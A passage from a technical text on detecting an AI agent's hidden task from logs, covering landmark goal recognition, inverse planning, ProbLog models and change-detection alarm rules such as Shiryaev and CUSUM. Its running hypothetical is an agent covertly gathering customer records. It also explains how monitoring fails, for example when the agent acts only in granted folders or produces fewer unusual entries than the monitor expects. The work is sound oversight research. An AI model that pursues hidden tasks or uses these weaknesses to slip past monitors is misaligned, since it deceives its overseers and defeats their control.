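Mistakes in the domain theory can also make the predictions wrong. Pereira studies theories in which the modeller has marked some preconditions and effects as merely possible. Each mark doubles the number of theories that could be correct, so five marks leave 32. If the manager isn't sure whether opening a folder requires a password, her cost differences may be wrong for both tasks.

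Pereira and his co-authors avoid most of the planning by using landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, an agent that gathers customer records must at some point have access to a customer's data. A program extracts the landmarks once and ranks the goals by the fraction of their landmarks that the agent has reached. A refined version gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) uses the fraction as the likelihood, so a goal with three of its four landmarks reached has a P(O | G) of 0.75. This is quick to compute but ignores everything the agent does between landmarks, so the likelihood is still 0.75 if the agent also opens forty unrelated folders.

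### Inverse planning, one action at a time

The cost difference gives a single likelihood for the whole log, which is enough if the task is fixed. If the task can switch, the filter needs a probability for each action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, get one by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the best available action but sometimes takes a worse one:

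P(action | goal, situation) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action now. Suppose a tidying agent must open one of two folders next. It would need five more actions in total if it opened the contracts folder and seven if it opened the customer folder. With β = 1, it opens the customer folder with probability 0.12. The manager can do the same calculation for H and use both results as emission probabilities. These probabilities depend on the agent's situation, so she must either be able to see the situation or include it in the hidden state.

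Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether people reason this way about one another. They showed participants a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and told them it was an intelligent alien. They then compared the participants' judgements with four models, which differ in what they assume about goals:

- The agent has one fixed goal.
- The agent's goal may change after each action, with probability γ.
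- The agent has a fixed final goal but may visit a subgoal on the way.
- The agent is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, and its earlier moves do not matter.

The model with changing goals is a hidden Markov model. The goal is the hidden state, γ controls the transitions, and the dot's moves are the observations. It has the same structure as the archive with a switch, except that the goal can change repeatedly and from any goal to any other. Setting γ to 0 gives the model with one fixed goal, and setting it to 1 gives the model that uses only the latest move.

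In the first experiment, 16 people watched the dot's path up to some point and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the dot "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same dot and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average judgements, on data not used to fit the model.

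| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the paths were easy to interpret. The difference comes from a few harder cases. In one, a wall stood between the dot and two of the goals, and the dot went round the wall instead of through a gap in it. The shortest way to the lower goal led through the gap, so participants considered the upper goal nearly twice as likely, even while the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well. The latest-move rule did not predict this preference. When the dot then turned towards the lower goal, participants changed their minds at once, but the model with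 one fixed goal still rated the upper goal more likely.

The second experiment required smoothing, for which a fixed-goal model gives the same answer at every point on a path. Participants' answers varied along the path, so both fixed-goal models fit them poorly.

In the third experiment, which is about detours, people who see a dot pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points conclude that it wants to go there. The model with changing goals treats each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more erratic behaviour instead of another visit to that square. A supervisor could make the same mistake about an agent that stops at the customer folder during every assignment, wherever the assignment starts. "It tidies and visits that folder on the way" describes this agent better than a series of unrelated switches between tasks.

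These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, not whether the judgements were right. The dots had no goals, only paths that the experimenters had drawn, and participants were instructed to treat the dot as an agent with a goal. The best value of γ also rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second, and β fell from 2.0 to 0.5, which Baker and colleagues attribute partly to the wording of the instructions and partly to the harder task. An observer therefore can't apply a switching rate from this work to a software agent.

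### Goals in continuous motion

Mazes and archives have separate steps, but a vehicle or a drone moves continuously, and its goal can be anywhere. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Goal Inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters*, define the agent's intent as a target point, a radius around it and a time by which the agent means to arrive. They assume that the agent heads straight for the target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, apart from disturbances of limited size:

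velocity = λ × (target − position) + disturbance

The constant λ is large enough to guarantee that the agent arrives on time. The observer starts with 1,200 random guesses of the intent. For each guess, the filter predicts the next position, corrects the prediction with a noisy measurement, and adjusts the guess's weight according to how well it fits. Occasionally it drops guesses with negligible weight, copies the good ones, and adds some new ones at random. Bui and colleagues' method for hierarchies of policies divides the work in a similar way.

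In 100 simulated runs, the agent started at least 10 metres from its target and had at least 20 seconds to get there. After 3.3 seconds on average, the estimate came within a threshold that Wang and colleagues had chosen and stayed there. By the end, the estimated target was off by about 0.23 metres and the arrival time by about 0.7 seconds.

These figures apply to what Wang and colleagues call compliant agents. The simulated agent moved by the same equation that the filter used to interpret its movement, and the observer knew the limit on the disturbances. An observer with the right equation can learn a lot about the target from a few seconds of movement, because the agent's direction and speed both depend on the target. An agent that stops on the way or goes round an obstacle doesn't follow the equation, and the runs don't show how much worse the estimate would be.

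### Learning from recorded behaviour

A supervisor who has logs from agents with known tasks can estimate the emission probabilities by counting, for example, how often a tidying agent opens odd folders. She doesn't need to know why it opens them. Albrecht and Stone describe observers who train a classifier on recorded interactions to recognise another agent's strategy. Getting enough examples of the right kind is difficult.

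Suppose the company has 1,000 log entries from ordinary tidying, of which 100 are unusual. If the entries are independent, the estimated probability of an unusual entry, 0.1, has a standard error of about 0.01. For agents gathering records, the company has only 20 entries from one old incident, of which 8 are unusual. That estimate, 0.4, has a standard error of about 0.11, so 0.29 and 0.51 are also reasonable values. For the manager's log r, u, u, r, u with a fixed task, those two values give final beliefs in H of 0.44 and 0.67, compared with the 0.600 she calculated. Unusual entries come in clumps, so these 20 contain less information than 20 independent entries would.

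More data will not help if the new agent behaves differently from the recorded ones. Albrecht and Stone list assumptions that an observer should check, including whether the agent makes decisions the same way over time and whether the observer knows which factors those decisions depend on. They warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the relevant factors are unknown and can't be reconstructed from the history. For example, if a company recorded its tidying logs in quiet months, every honest agent might look suspicious at the end of the year, when old contracts expire.

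Planning has the advantage that it can predict behaviour in an archive no agent has visited before. Pereira combines the two approaches by training a neural network on past observations to predict the effects of actions, then running goal recognition on the learned model. This method needs data about how the environment works but no examples of agents pursuing the hidden task.

### When the true task is not on the list

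Every method so far compares the candidate tasks on a list. Gusmão and colleagues assume that the list is exhaustive, and Pereira's definition of the problem requires it to include the correct goal. A supervisor who suspects a hidden task can't be sure that the list includes it. The filter makes the probabilities of the listed tasks add up to 1 at every step, so if the true task is missing, the others receive the probability it should have had. Over a long log, nearly all the probability goes to whichever candidate predicts the entries best, even if it predicts them poorly.

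In the basic version of the archive, the likelihood ratio is 4 for an unusual entry and two thirds for any other entry. Their effects balance when about 23 percent of the entries are unusual. If a third task produces a larger share of unusual entries, the belief in H approaches 1, and if it produces a smaller share, the belief approaches 0.

Suppose the agent is building a search index that someone else in the company asked for, and 30 of its first 100 log entries are unusual. The odds of H are then about 29,000 to 1, so the manager is wrongly almost certain that the agent is gathering customer records. The error can also go the other way. If the agent is secretly copying payroll data and 20 of its first 100 entries are unusual, the probability of H is about 0.0005, even though a tidying agent should produce only half as many unusual entries.

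The belief doesn't show this, because it only compares the candidates with one another. The manager has to check separately whether the leading candidate predicts the log well. Under H, she should expect about 40 unusual entries in 100, give or take 5, so 30 is a little low but possible. In 300 entries she should expect 120, give or take 8 or 9, so if she finds only 90, H is a poor explanation too.

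The manager can also build the check into the model by adding "something else" to the list of tasks. Since its rate of unusual entries is unknown, she can treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable beforehand. For the agent that is building an index, this catch-all makes the first 100 entries about as probable as H does. It makes the first 300 entries, which include 90 unusual ones, 43 times as probable as H does, so it would become more probable than H even if its prior were only a fifth as large. But the manager still wouldn't know what the agent is doing or whether it is harmful. The catch-all can also lower H's probability when the agent is gathering records but the manager put the wrong rate in her table.

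### Where the priors come from

Many goal recognition methods have a place for priors, but Gusmão and colleagues point out that hardly any use it, and most treat all goals as equally probable. They estimate the priors from repeated episodes instead. If an agent has preferred some goals in the past, its record shows how probable each goal is next time:

prior of G = (k + times the agent pursued G) / (k × number of goals + total count)

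The constant k adds k imaginary cases of each task to the count. Without them, a task that had never come up would have a prior of zero, and no evidence could raise it. Suppose the company has audited 18 earlier agents and all of them were tidying. With two tasks on the list and k = 1, the prior of H is 1/20, which is the manager's 0.05. With k = 10, it would be 0.26. The prior of a task nobody has seen therefore depends heavily on k, which somebody has to choose.

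The counts also have to be right. Gusmão and colleagues knew the true goal of each episode in their experiments and counted only the episodes in which their method had recognised it. A supervisor usually knows which task she assigned, but the agent may be pursuing another. If two of the 18 earlier agents had hidden tasks that the audit missed, the prior would be too low.

Good priors help most when there is little to observe. In one test, the agent had a favourite goal that it pursued half the time. With a tenth of its actions visible, the estimated priors raised accuracy on the lettered blocks from 21.9 to 43.9 percent, and on a delivery problem from 62.2 to 79.6 percent. But when all the actions were visible, the priors lowered accuracy on the blocks from 100 to 65.6 percent, probably partly because of how the test counted ties. Without priors, an average of 1.5 goals tied for first place,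 and an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among them. The priors broke the ties, presumably often in favour of the agent's favourite when it was pursuing another goal.

Equal priors aren't neutral either, because they depend on how finely the observer divides the list of tasks. With only A and H on the list, H gets a probability of 0.5, as in the auditor's priors. If the auditor replaces H with four separate tasks, for gathering customer, payroll, supplier and legal records, the hidden tasks get a combined probability of 0.8.

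## Writing the model as a probabilistic logic program

Each task that the manager adds to her list gives her table another column of probabilities. Adding objects, places and permissions makes the table grow much faster. If each of the fifty folders in an archive can be open or closed to the agent, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of permissions, and the hundred pairs of task and folder become more than 10¹⁷ hidden states. Nobody could fill in such a table, and most of its rows would repeat the same few facts about how agents treat folders.

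The observations have the same problem. *Logical Hidden Markov Models* (Kersting, De Raedt and Raiko, 2006) discusses logs of computer commands that name both a program and a file. An ordinary hidden Markov model must either use a separate symbol for every combination of program and file or leave out the file names and lose information. The manager's r and u also leave out the folder names.

Rules with variables avoid the repetition. For example, the rule "An agent gathering records produces an unusual entry in folder F with probability 0.4" covers every folder in an archive of any size.

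### How ProbLog defines a probability

ProbLog is a language for writing probabilistic logic programs, based on Prolog. Each probabilistic fact in a program holds with a stated probability, independently of the others, and rules derive further facts from these.

*Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) explains the language with a burglar alarm. A burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. John and Mary each hear the alarm with probability 0.7, and whoever hears it calls.

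Each probabilistic fact in the program works like the toss of a biased coin. Once the coins are tossed, the rules determine everything else, and the result is a possible world. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the coin results. The alarm program has four coins and therefore 16 worlds. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) describes this as the probability that the statement is provable in a randomly sampled program.

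Evidence removes the worlds that don't fit it. If John calls, six of the 16 worlds remain, with a total probability of 0.196. The four that contain a burglary have a total probability of 0.07. The probability of a burglary given John's call is therefore 0.07 / 0.196, or about 0.357.

ProbLog makes a closed-world assumption, so anything the rules can't derive is false. No rule lets the alarm go off by itself, so it never does. The rules must also make every statement either true or false in every world, which *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) calls being "uniformly total". A program with the rules "the agent is trusted if it is not suspected" and "the agent is suspected if it is not trusted" fails this condition, because the rules don't determine which of the two is true.

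### The archive as a program

The basic version of the archive, with three log entries, takes four lines:

```
0.05::hidden.
entry(1).  entry(2).  entry(3).
0.4::unusual(E) :- entry(E), hidden.
0.1::unusual(E) :- entry(E), \+hidden.
```

`hidden` means "the task is H", `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "not". The variable E stands for any entry. Under the closed-world assumption, an entry is routine unless a rule makes it unusual.

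A probability in front of a rule adds one coin for each entry the rule applies to. There are seven coins, one for the task and three for each of the two rules, so the program has 128 worlds. The manager tells the program that entry 1 is not unusual and that entries 2 and 3 are, which leaves 16 worlds. In eight of them the task is H, and in the other eight it is A. Within each group, the worlds differ only in the coins of the rule that does not apply, whose probabilities add up to 1. The totals are therefore:

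- H: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.00480
- A: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00855

The probability of H is 0.00480 / (0.00480 + 0.00855), or 0.360, the same as the filter's value after r, u, u.

For the version with a switch, `hidden` must refer to a particular entry, and the program needs two more rules. One carries a hidden task over from each entry to the next, and the other introduces it with probability 0.02 if the agent did not already have it. The program then gives H a probability of 0.500 at the third entry, which again matches the filter's result.

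### An exception for granted access

Suppose the log also names the folder for each entry, and the manager keeps a list of folders to which she has given the agent access for some special job. She should expect unusual entries in those folders whichever task the agent has. One more rule covers this:

```
0.8::unusual(E) :- in(E, F), granted(F).
```

The earlier rules still apply, and an entry is unusual if at least one rule makes it unusual. In a granted folder, the probability of an unusual entry is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 for a tidying agent and 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88 for an agent gathering records, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.07.

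If only the third entry is in a granted folder, the belief in H after r, u, u is 0.131 instead of 0.360. If both unusual entries are in granted folders, it is 0.039. So an agent that gathers records only where it has permission leaves almost no evidence in this log.

If the manager doesn't remember whether she granted access to the payroll folder, she can write `0.5::granted(payroll)` and query both the grant and the task. If both unusual entries are in that folder, the probability of H is 0.046 and the probability that she granted access is 0.98.

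Rules can also refer to themselves. For example, two rules can state that the agent has access to a folder if the manager granted it, or if a folder the agent already has access to contains a shortcut to that folder. The same two rules cover any number of shortcuts. Fierens and colleagues note that Markov logic, a related language built on first-order logic, can't express definitions of this kind in general.

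### Recognising intentions in a smart home

*Intention Recognition With ProbLog* (Smith, Belle and Petrick, 2022) uses ProbLog to infer what a person at home intends to do, so that the house can help, for instance by reminding an elderly resident to take medicine with dinner. In its three-layer model, circumstances such as the time of day affect the probability of each intention, and the intentions affect the probability of each action. In the kitchen example, a resident intends to prepare a meal with probability 0.8 at midday but only 0.2 in the afternoon. When someone opens the fridge in the afternoon, the system can therefore infer, before seeing another action, that they are more likely to want a drink or a snack.

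The experiment had eight intentions, 27 actions and one circumstance, the time of day. Smith and colleagues generated the data with a script by Ramírez and Geffner that produces a sequence of actions for a given goal. They changed it so that the goal depended on the time of day. In the morning, for example, the goal was breakfast with probability 0.8. They tested the model on 500 examples with some of the actions removed at random, and averaged the results of three repeats. The table shows the accuracy they report, which is the share of examples in which the most probable intention was the right one.

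| Actions observed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.73 |
| 60% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.62 |

The rise at 90 percent appeared every time they reran the experiment, and they can't explain it. Otherwise accuracy falls slowly, probably in part because the model treats a missing action as unknown rather than as not done.

The results don't show how much the actions contributed. The score of 0.75 is well above the one in eight expected from guessing at random among eight intentions. But in the morning, a system that looked only at the clock and always guessed breakfast would be right about 80 percent of the time.

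The experiment also differs from the manager's problem. Smith and colleagues consider only people who don't know that anyone is trying to infer their intentions, and random gaps harm the inference less than gaps an agent chooses. Their model records only whether each action happened, so opening the fridge five times counts the same as opening it once, and the order of actions doesn't matter. The manager's inference depends on repeated log entries and, if the task can switch, on the order of the entries.

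Smith and colleagues set the probabilities by hand, and they think this is the main reason the accuracy wasn't higher. ProbLog can learn probabilities from data, but its learning procedure was too inefficient for their large models and worked only for single rules.

### P-log and logical hidden Markov models

*Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (Baral, Gelfond and Rushton, 2008) presents P-log, which also defines probabilities over possible worlds. Unlike ProbLog as described here, P-log has separate commands for observing that something happened and for making it happen. In one of the paper's examples, seeing a rat die raises the probability that it ate arsenic, but shooting the rat leaves that probability at 0.4. Similarly, if the manager orders the agent to open a payroll file, the resulting unusual entry is not evidence of H. In P-log she would record the entry as her own intervention,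 while in the ProbLog program she would have to write another exception.

In P-log, new information can also create possible worlds. A program can fix the task as A in normal circumstances and make it uncertain after a security breach. If the manager learns of a breach, H becomes possible, whereas Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. But P-log allows only a finite number of random choices, so a program can describe only a limited period of time. Smith and colleagues also find P-log's notation for probabilities much less straightforward than ProbLog's.

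Han and Pereira, in *Intention-based Decision Making via Intention Recognition and its Applications*, use P-log to model Aesop's fable of the fox who praises a crow to make her sing and drop her cheese. After the praise, the probability that the fox wants food is 0.93, territory 0.88, and to please the crow 0.09. These add up to more than 1 because the fox can have several intentions at once. An archive program could likewise have separate facts for tidying and gathering records, which would allow for an agent that does both. The praise is evidence about only some of the fox's intentions. It raises the probability that he wants food from about 0.55, but barely changes the probability that he wants territory, which was 0.89 before the praise.

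Logical hidden Markov models keep the step-by-step structure of an ordinary hidden Markov model but allow variables in the states and observations. With a single transition, a modeller can specify that a user who has edited file F is likely to process the same file next, whatever F is. If several transitions apply, only the most specific one is used, so the modeller can write a general rule and then add exceptions. Kersting and colleagues show that such a model can be at least ten times smaller than the equivalent ordinary one. For the archive, this would be a natural way to represent an agent that opens a folder and then copies from the same folder. The variables mainly make the model shorter to write, since their version of the filter still works through the actual files.

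### Large programs and wrong rules

Each extra log entry adds two coins to the archive program and multiplies the number of worlds by four. Thirty entries give 2⁶¹ worlds, or over 10¹⁸, which is too many for ProbLog to list. Fierens and colleagues describe how ProbLog instead starts by dropping everything that doesn't affect the query. In the alarm example, it drops the part about Mary if the only evidence is John's call. It then replaces the variables with actual names, turns the rules and evidence into a logical formula, and adds up the weights of all the ways to make the formula true. This last step is called weighted model counting, and good algorithms for it reuse parts of the calculation.

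In the archive with a fixed task, the entries are independent once the task is known, so the sum splits into short products like those above. If many uncertain facts depend on one another, as permissions linked by shortcuts might, the sum may not split this way, and the time for an exact answer can grow exponentially. Replacing variables with names also takes a lot of computation. A rule that mentions any three folders has 125,000 instances in an archive of fifty, and *Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck* (2019) treats this step as a separate bottleneck.

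An exact calculation can still give a wrong answer if the program's rules are wrong. Baral and colleagues show this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3. If the programmer leaves out the rule that the host can't open the door with the prize, the program gives 1/2 instead, and nothing in the output shows that a rule is missing.

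The manager could make a similar mistake if she granted the agent access to a folder by phone and forgot to add it to her list. Under the closed-world assumption, the program would treat the folder as not granted. After ten unusual entries there, it would compute odds of about 55,000 to 1 for H. If the grant were on the list, the probability of H would be about 0.10.

### What the rules add

Rewriting the table as a program leaves the belief at 0.360 because the program contains the same numbers. The 0.4 is just as unreliable as before. The rule about granted access changed the belief because the manager supplied new information, her list of grants. If she knew nothing about the grants, the rule wouldn't help her tell the tasks apart.

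Rules make the model easier to inspect. If the auditor disagrees with the manager's conclusion, he can find the rule he objects to, change it and run the program again, which would be much harder with a table of a million rows. Smith and colleagues consider this readability one of ProbLog's main advantages, though they add that how well people understand such models still has to be tested, which they plan to do. One of their own examples shows how easily a rule can be misread. The rule gives a probability of 0.9 that someone who intends to make another person a hot drink takes that person's mug. Their explanation reverses this, describing 0.9 as the probability that someone who has taken the mug intends to make the drink.

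ProbLog can also look for the single most probable world that fits the evidence. Like the Viterbi algorithm's most probable sequence, this world can point to a different task than the belief does. For the log r, u, u, the agent is gathering records in the most probable world, although the probability of H is only 0.360. That world has a probability of 0.0035, compared with 0.0018 for the most probable world in which the agent is tidying. The difference comes from the coins of the rule that does not apply, which don't affect the log but still count towards a single world's probability. The manager should therefore query the task itself.

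## Detecting a switch to a hidden task

The filter updates the manager's belief after every log entry, but she still has to decide when to act. If she stops the agent at the first unusual entry, she will keep interrupting agents that are only tidying. If she waits until she is almost certain, an agent that has switched to gathering records may have finished by then.

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this choice. It grew out of quality control, where inspectors needed to notice when a manufacturing process had gone wrong. The change point is the first step at which the observations follow a new distribution. In the archive, this is the first entry that the agent produces with task H. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, measure the quality of an alarm rule by two quantities:

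- The false alarm probability is the probability that the alarm comes before the change point.
- The average detection delay is the average number of steps from the change point to the alarm. A false alarm counts as a delay of zero.

A manager can easily keep either the delay or the chance of a false alarm low if she ignores the other. If she raises an alarm at the first entry, whatever it is, there is no delay, but the alarm is false with probability 0.95. She can avoid false alarms entirely by never raising one, but then she never catches anyone. Requiring more evidence before each alarm protects honest agents that happen to produce a run of unusual entries, but it also lengthens the delay after a switch, because the extra evidence takes time to arrive.

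### Shiryaev's rule

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev's rule uses the belief from the filter. The manager chooses a, the false alarm probability she will tolerate, and raises the alarm when

odds of H ≥ (1 − a) / a

With a = 0.3, the alarm goes off when the odds reach 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, which corresponds to a belief of 0.7. In the version of the archive with a switch, the log r, u, u, r, u sets off the alarm at the fifth entry, where the belief is 0.744.

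The alarm goes off only when the belief in H is at least 1 − a, so the probability that the agent is still tidying is then at most a. This bound holds for every log that ends in an alarm, so it also holds on average across those logs. For the manager's log, the probability that the alarm is false is 0.256. These guarantees depend on the numbers in her table being right.

With a = 0.1, she would have to keep watching. An unusual sixth entry would raise her belief to 0.923 and set off the alarm, while a routine one would lower it to 0.666.

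The best rule raises an alarm when the observer's belief that the agent has switched tasks reaches a fixed threshold. Shiryaev proved that no other rule with the same false alarm probability has a shorter average delay, if the log entries are independent given the change point and a switch that hasn't happened yet is equally probable at every step. A threshold on the belief is enough because the belief contains everything in the log that matters for the decision.

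The rule depends on the prior probability of switching as well as on the log. Even if the manager never opened the log, the probability that the agent is still tidying would fall below 0.3 at entry 59, because the agent would have had so many chances to switch. If the switching probability were 0.10 instead of 0.02, the same log would set off the alarm even with a = 0.1. The log would not set it off even with a = 0.3 if the switching probability were 0.

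### The cumulative sum rule

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, needs no prior and no switching probability. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it as an improvement on Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. In the archive, a rule like Shewhart's would raise an alarm at any unusual entry. It would catch a switch within 2.5 entries on average, but would also raise a false alarm about once every ten entries of ordinary tidying.

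Page's rule instead adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and goes back to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(P(oₙ | H) / P(oₙ | A))), with W₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. With natural logarithms, an unusual entry adds log 4, or 1.39, to W, and a routine entry subtracts 0.41. The table shows both rules applied to the manager's log.

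| Entry | Log likelihood ratio | Cumulative sum | Odds of H | Belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: r | −0.41 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| 2: u | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.184 |
| 3: u | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 4: r | −0.41 | 2.37 | 0.69 | 0.409 |
| 5: u | 1.39 | 3.75 | 2.91 | 0.744 |

With a threshold of 3, the cumulative sum also sets off the alarm at the fifth entry.

The reset stops a long run of routine entries from hiding a later switch. Without it, the sum would be −8.1 after twenty routine entries, and reaching 3 would take nine unusual entries in a row. With the reset, it takes three unusual entries, the same number that Shiryaev's rule needs with a = 0.3.

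The sum also equals the largest log likelihood ratio that any starting point for H would give. For the manager's log, the best starting point is the second entry, just after the sum was last at zero. The Viterbi path has H from the first entry because the algorithm also uses the prior, which makes a hidden task at the start more probable than a switch at any particular later entry.

Without a prior, the false alarm probability has no definite value, so Veeravalli and Banerjee measure false alarms by the average time until one occurs when no change ever happens. A threshold of b guarantees an average of at least eᵇ steps, which is about 20 for b = 3. The actual average in the archive is much longer, about 190 entries, but an agent that produces a thousand entries a day would still trigger about five false alarms a day.

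George Moustakides later proved that no rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. He used Gary Lorden's measure, which takes the delay for the least favourable change point and earlier observations. CUSUM's worst case is a switch that comes when the sum is at zero.

### How long the alarm takes

The time to an alarm depends on how quickly the sum rises after the switch. Its average change per entry under H is

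0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.311

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of H from A, which is the average log likelihood ratio when H is true. While the agent is tidying, the average is −0.226, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

Suppose the sum starts at zero when the agent switches. A result called Wald's identity states that the average total of a running sum equals the average number of steps times the average step. At the alarm the total is roughly the threshold, so

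average delay ≈ threshold / Kullback-Leibler divergence = 3 / 0.311 ≈ 10 entries

The approximation ignores that the sum usually overshoots the threshold, which lengthens the delay, and that it sometimes resets on the way up, which shortens it. In the archive these effects nearly cancel, and a direct calculation gives a delay of about 9.5 entries, counting the first one under H. The manager's log sets off the alarm sooner because three of its five entries are unusual, more than even H would produce on average.

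Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the guaranteed average time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only about 3.2 entries to the delay. A threshold of 10 would guarantee an average of at least 22,000 entries between false alarms and give a delay of about 32 entries.

A similar formula applies to Shiryaev's rule when the tolerated false alarm probability, a, is small. The average delay is roughly |log a| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and ρ is the probability of a switch at each step. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that this can be inaccurate if a is not very small. They simulated a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean changes from 0 to 1, with ρ = 0.01. The table compares their results with the formula.

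| Tolerated a | False alarm probability in simulation | Average delay in simulation | Delay from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.122 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0056 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.00056 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000056 | 27.6 | 22.6 |

The formula underestimates the delay because it leaves out the time the observer's odds take to climb from the very low value they have before the change. The simulations also show that more caution adds relatively little delay. Reducing a by a factor of ten thousand, from 0.1 to 0.00001, only triples the delay.

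Caution delays detection more when the two distributions are hard to tell apart. In another of their examples, the measurement's average rises only from 0 to 0.1. Nobody could see this change in a plot, and Shiryaev's rule takes about 500 steps to detect it.

### When the observer has the wrong distributions

These delays apply when the observer knows how the agent behaves before and after the switch. Suppose the agent gathers records more carefully than the manager expects, so that 20 percent of its entries are unusual instead of 40. If she knew this, she could adjust her likelihood ratios, and the delay at a threshold of 3 would be about 68 entries. If she keeps the old ratios, the sum falls by an average of 0.047 per entry, because about 23 percent of entries must be unusual for it to stay level on average. The alarm will then go off only after a chance run of unusual entries.

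Using the wrong distribution for tidying causes false alarms instead. In the version of the archive with messy folders, 45 percent of the entries a tidying agent produces in a messy folder are unusual. If the manager ignores the folders, the sum rises by about 0.40 per entry there. She will get a false alarm after about seven or eight entries, sooner than she would catch an agent that really was gathering records. To avoid this, she has to track the folder along with the task.

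### An agent that switches between two targets

In *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies*, Meng, Li and Ornik (2026) study a case where the observer must track the agent's situation. An agent heads for one of two known targets and may switch to the other on the way, with the same probability at every step. The observer knows where the agent starts but afterwards gets only noisy measurements of its position, some of them badly wrong. The hidden state consists of the agent's true position, direction and current target.

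Meng and colleagues assume that the observer knows the guidance law for each target, which is the rule that determines how the agent steers from any position. This is like a manager knowing exactly how an agent would gather records. In their case study, a missile minimizes its distance from the target and its control effort over the flight, so the observer can calculate exactly how it would move before and after a switch.

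After a switch, the agent's expected position depends on when it switched. The observer therefore needs a separate filter for each possible switching time, and one for no switch. Each filter predicts the next position, and the likelihood ratio uses the probability each filter gives to the new measurement. Both alarm rules then work as before.

A single outlier could distort all these predictions, so the filters give less weight to probable outliers. In the case study, each coordinate of each measurement has a 2 percent chance of being an outlier. If the filter's estimate of the agent's position has no uncertainty, a measurement two standard deviations away has about a 0.04 probability of being an outlier. At four standard deviations, the probability is 0.90, and the measurement gets only about 17 percent of its normal weight. The filters summarise the position by an average and a spread,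 which should take less computation than a particle filter, which tracks many random guesses.

The two targets are about 0.45 units apart, and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 in one direction and 0.24 in the other, so a single measurement is weak evidence of which target the missile is heading for. Earlier switches produce smoother paths and are harder to detect.

Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the missile switched at time 0.1, after ten measurements. By time 0.6, fifty measurements later, the observer was almost certain that a switch had happened. Most CUSUM alarms came around time 0.5. In the one run they show in detail, CUSUM raised its alarm later than Shiryaev's rule did with a = 0.001.

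All of the runs Meng and colleagues report contain a switch at the same moment, so the results don't show how often the method would raise an alarm about a missile that kept to its first target. Meng and colleagues also give no overall rate of correct detections, and they describe the method as more efficient than earlier ones but report no computing times. The simulated missile followed its guidance laws perfectly, with no random disturbance to its motion. The results are best read as a demonstration that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Meng and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know the guidance law could estimate it while testing for a switch, but they leave this to future work.

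They call the switch deceptive because the noise makes it hard to notice. Being hard to notice does not make a switch deceptive under the definition used here. In the simulations, chance determines when the missile switches and the noise comes from the observer's sensors, so the missile does nothing in order to affect the observer's belief.

### Switches that come and go

An agent may also gather records for an hour and then return to tidying. Lefebvre, Seatzu and colleagues (2022) allow for such a return in *Probabilistic state estimation for labeled continuous time Markov models*, which models cyber-attacks that tamper with a system's output. The system is either in its normal mode or under one of several attacks, and the observer cannot see when an attack starts, ends or changes. The observer always reports the most probable mode, with a confidence index that is 1 when the mode is certain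 and 0 when all modes are equally probable. Events can happen at any time, so the length of the gaps between observations is also evidence about the mode.

In an example from Lefebvre and colleagues, a short normal period separates two attacks, and a probabilistic observer detects both after small delays. They compare it with an observer that uses only logic and reports a mode when no other could have produced the observations. The logical observer makes no errors, but it never identifies the first attack. The probabilistic observer can be wrong, and its confidence drops noticeably around the start of that attack. The example is a single simulated sequence of 27 observations, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

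### Teammates that leave the plan

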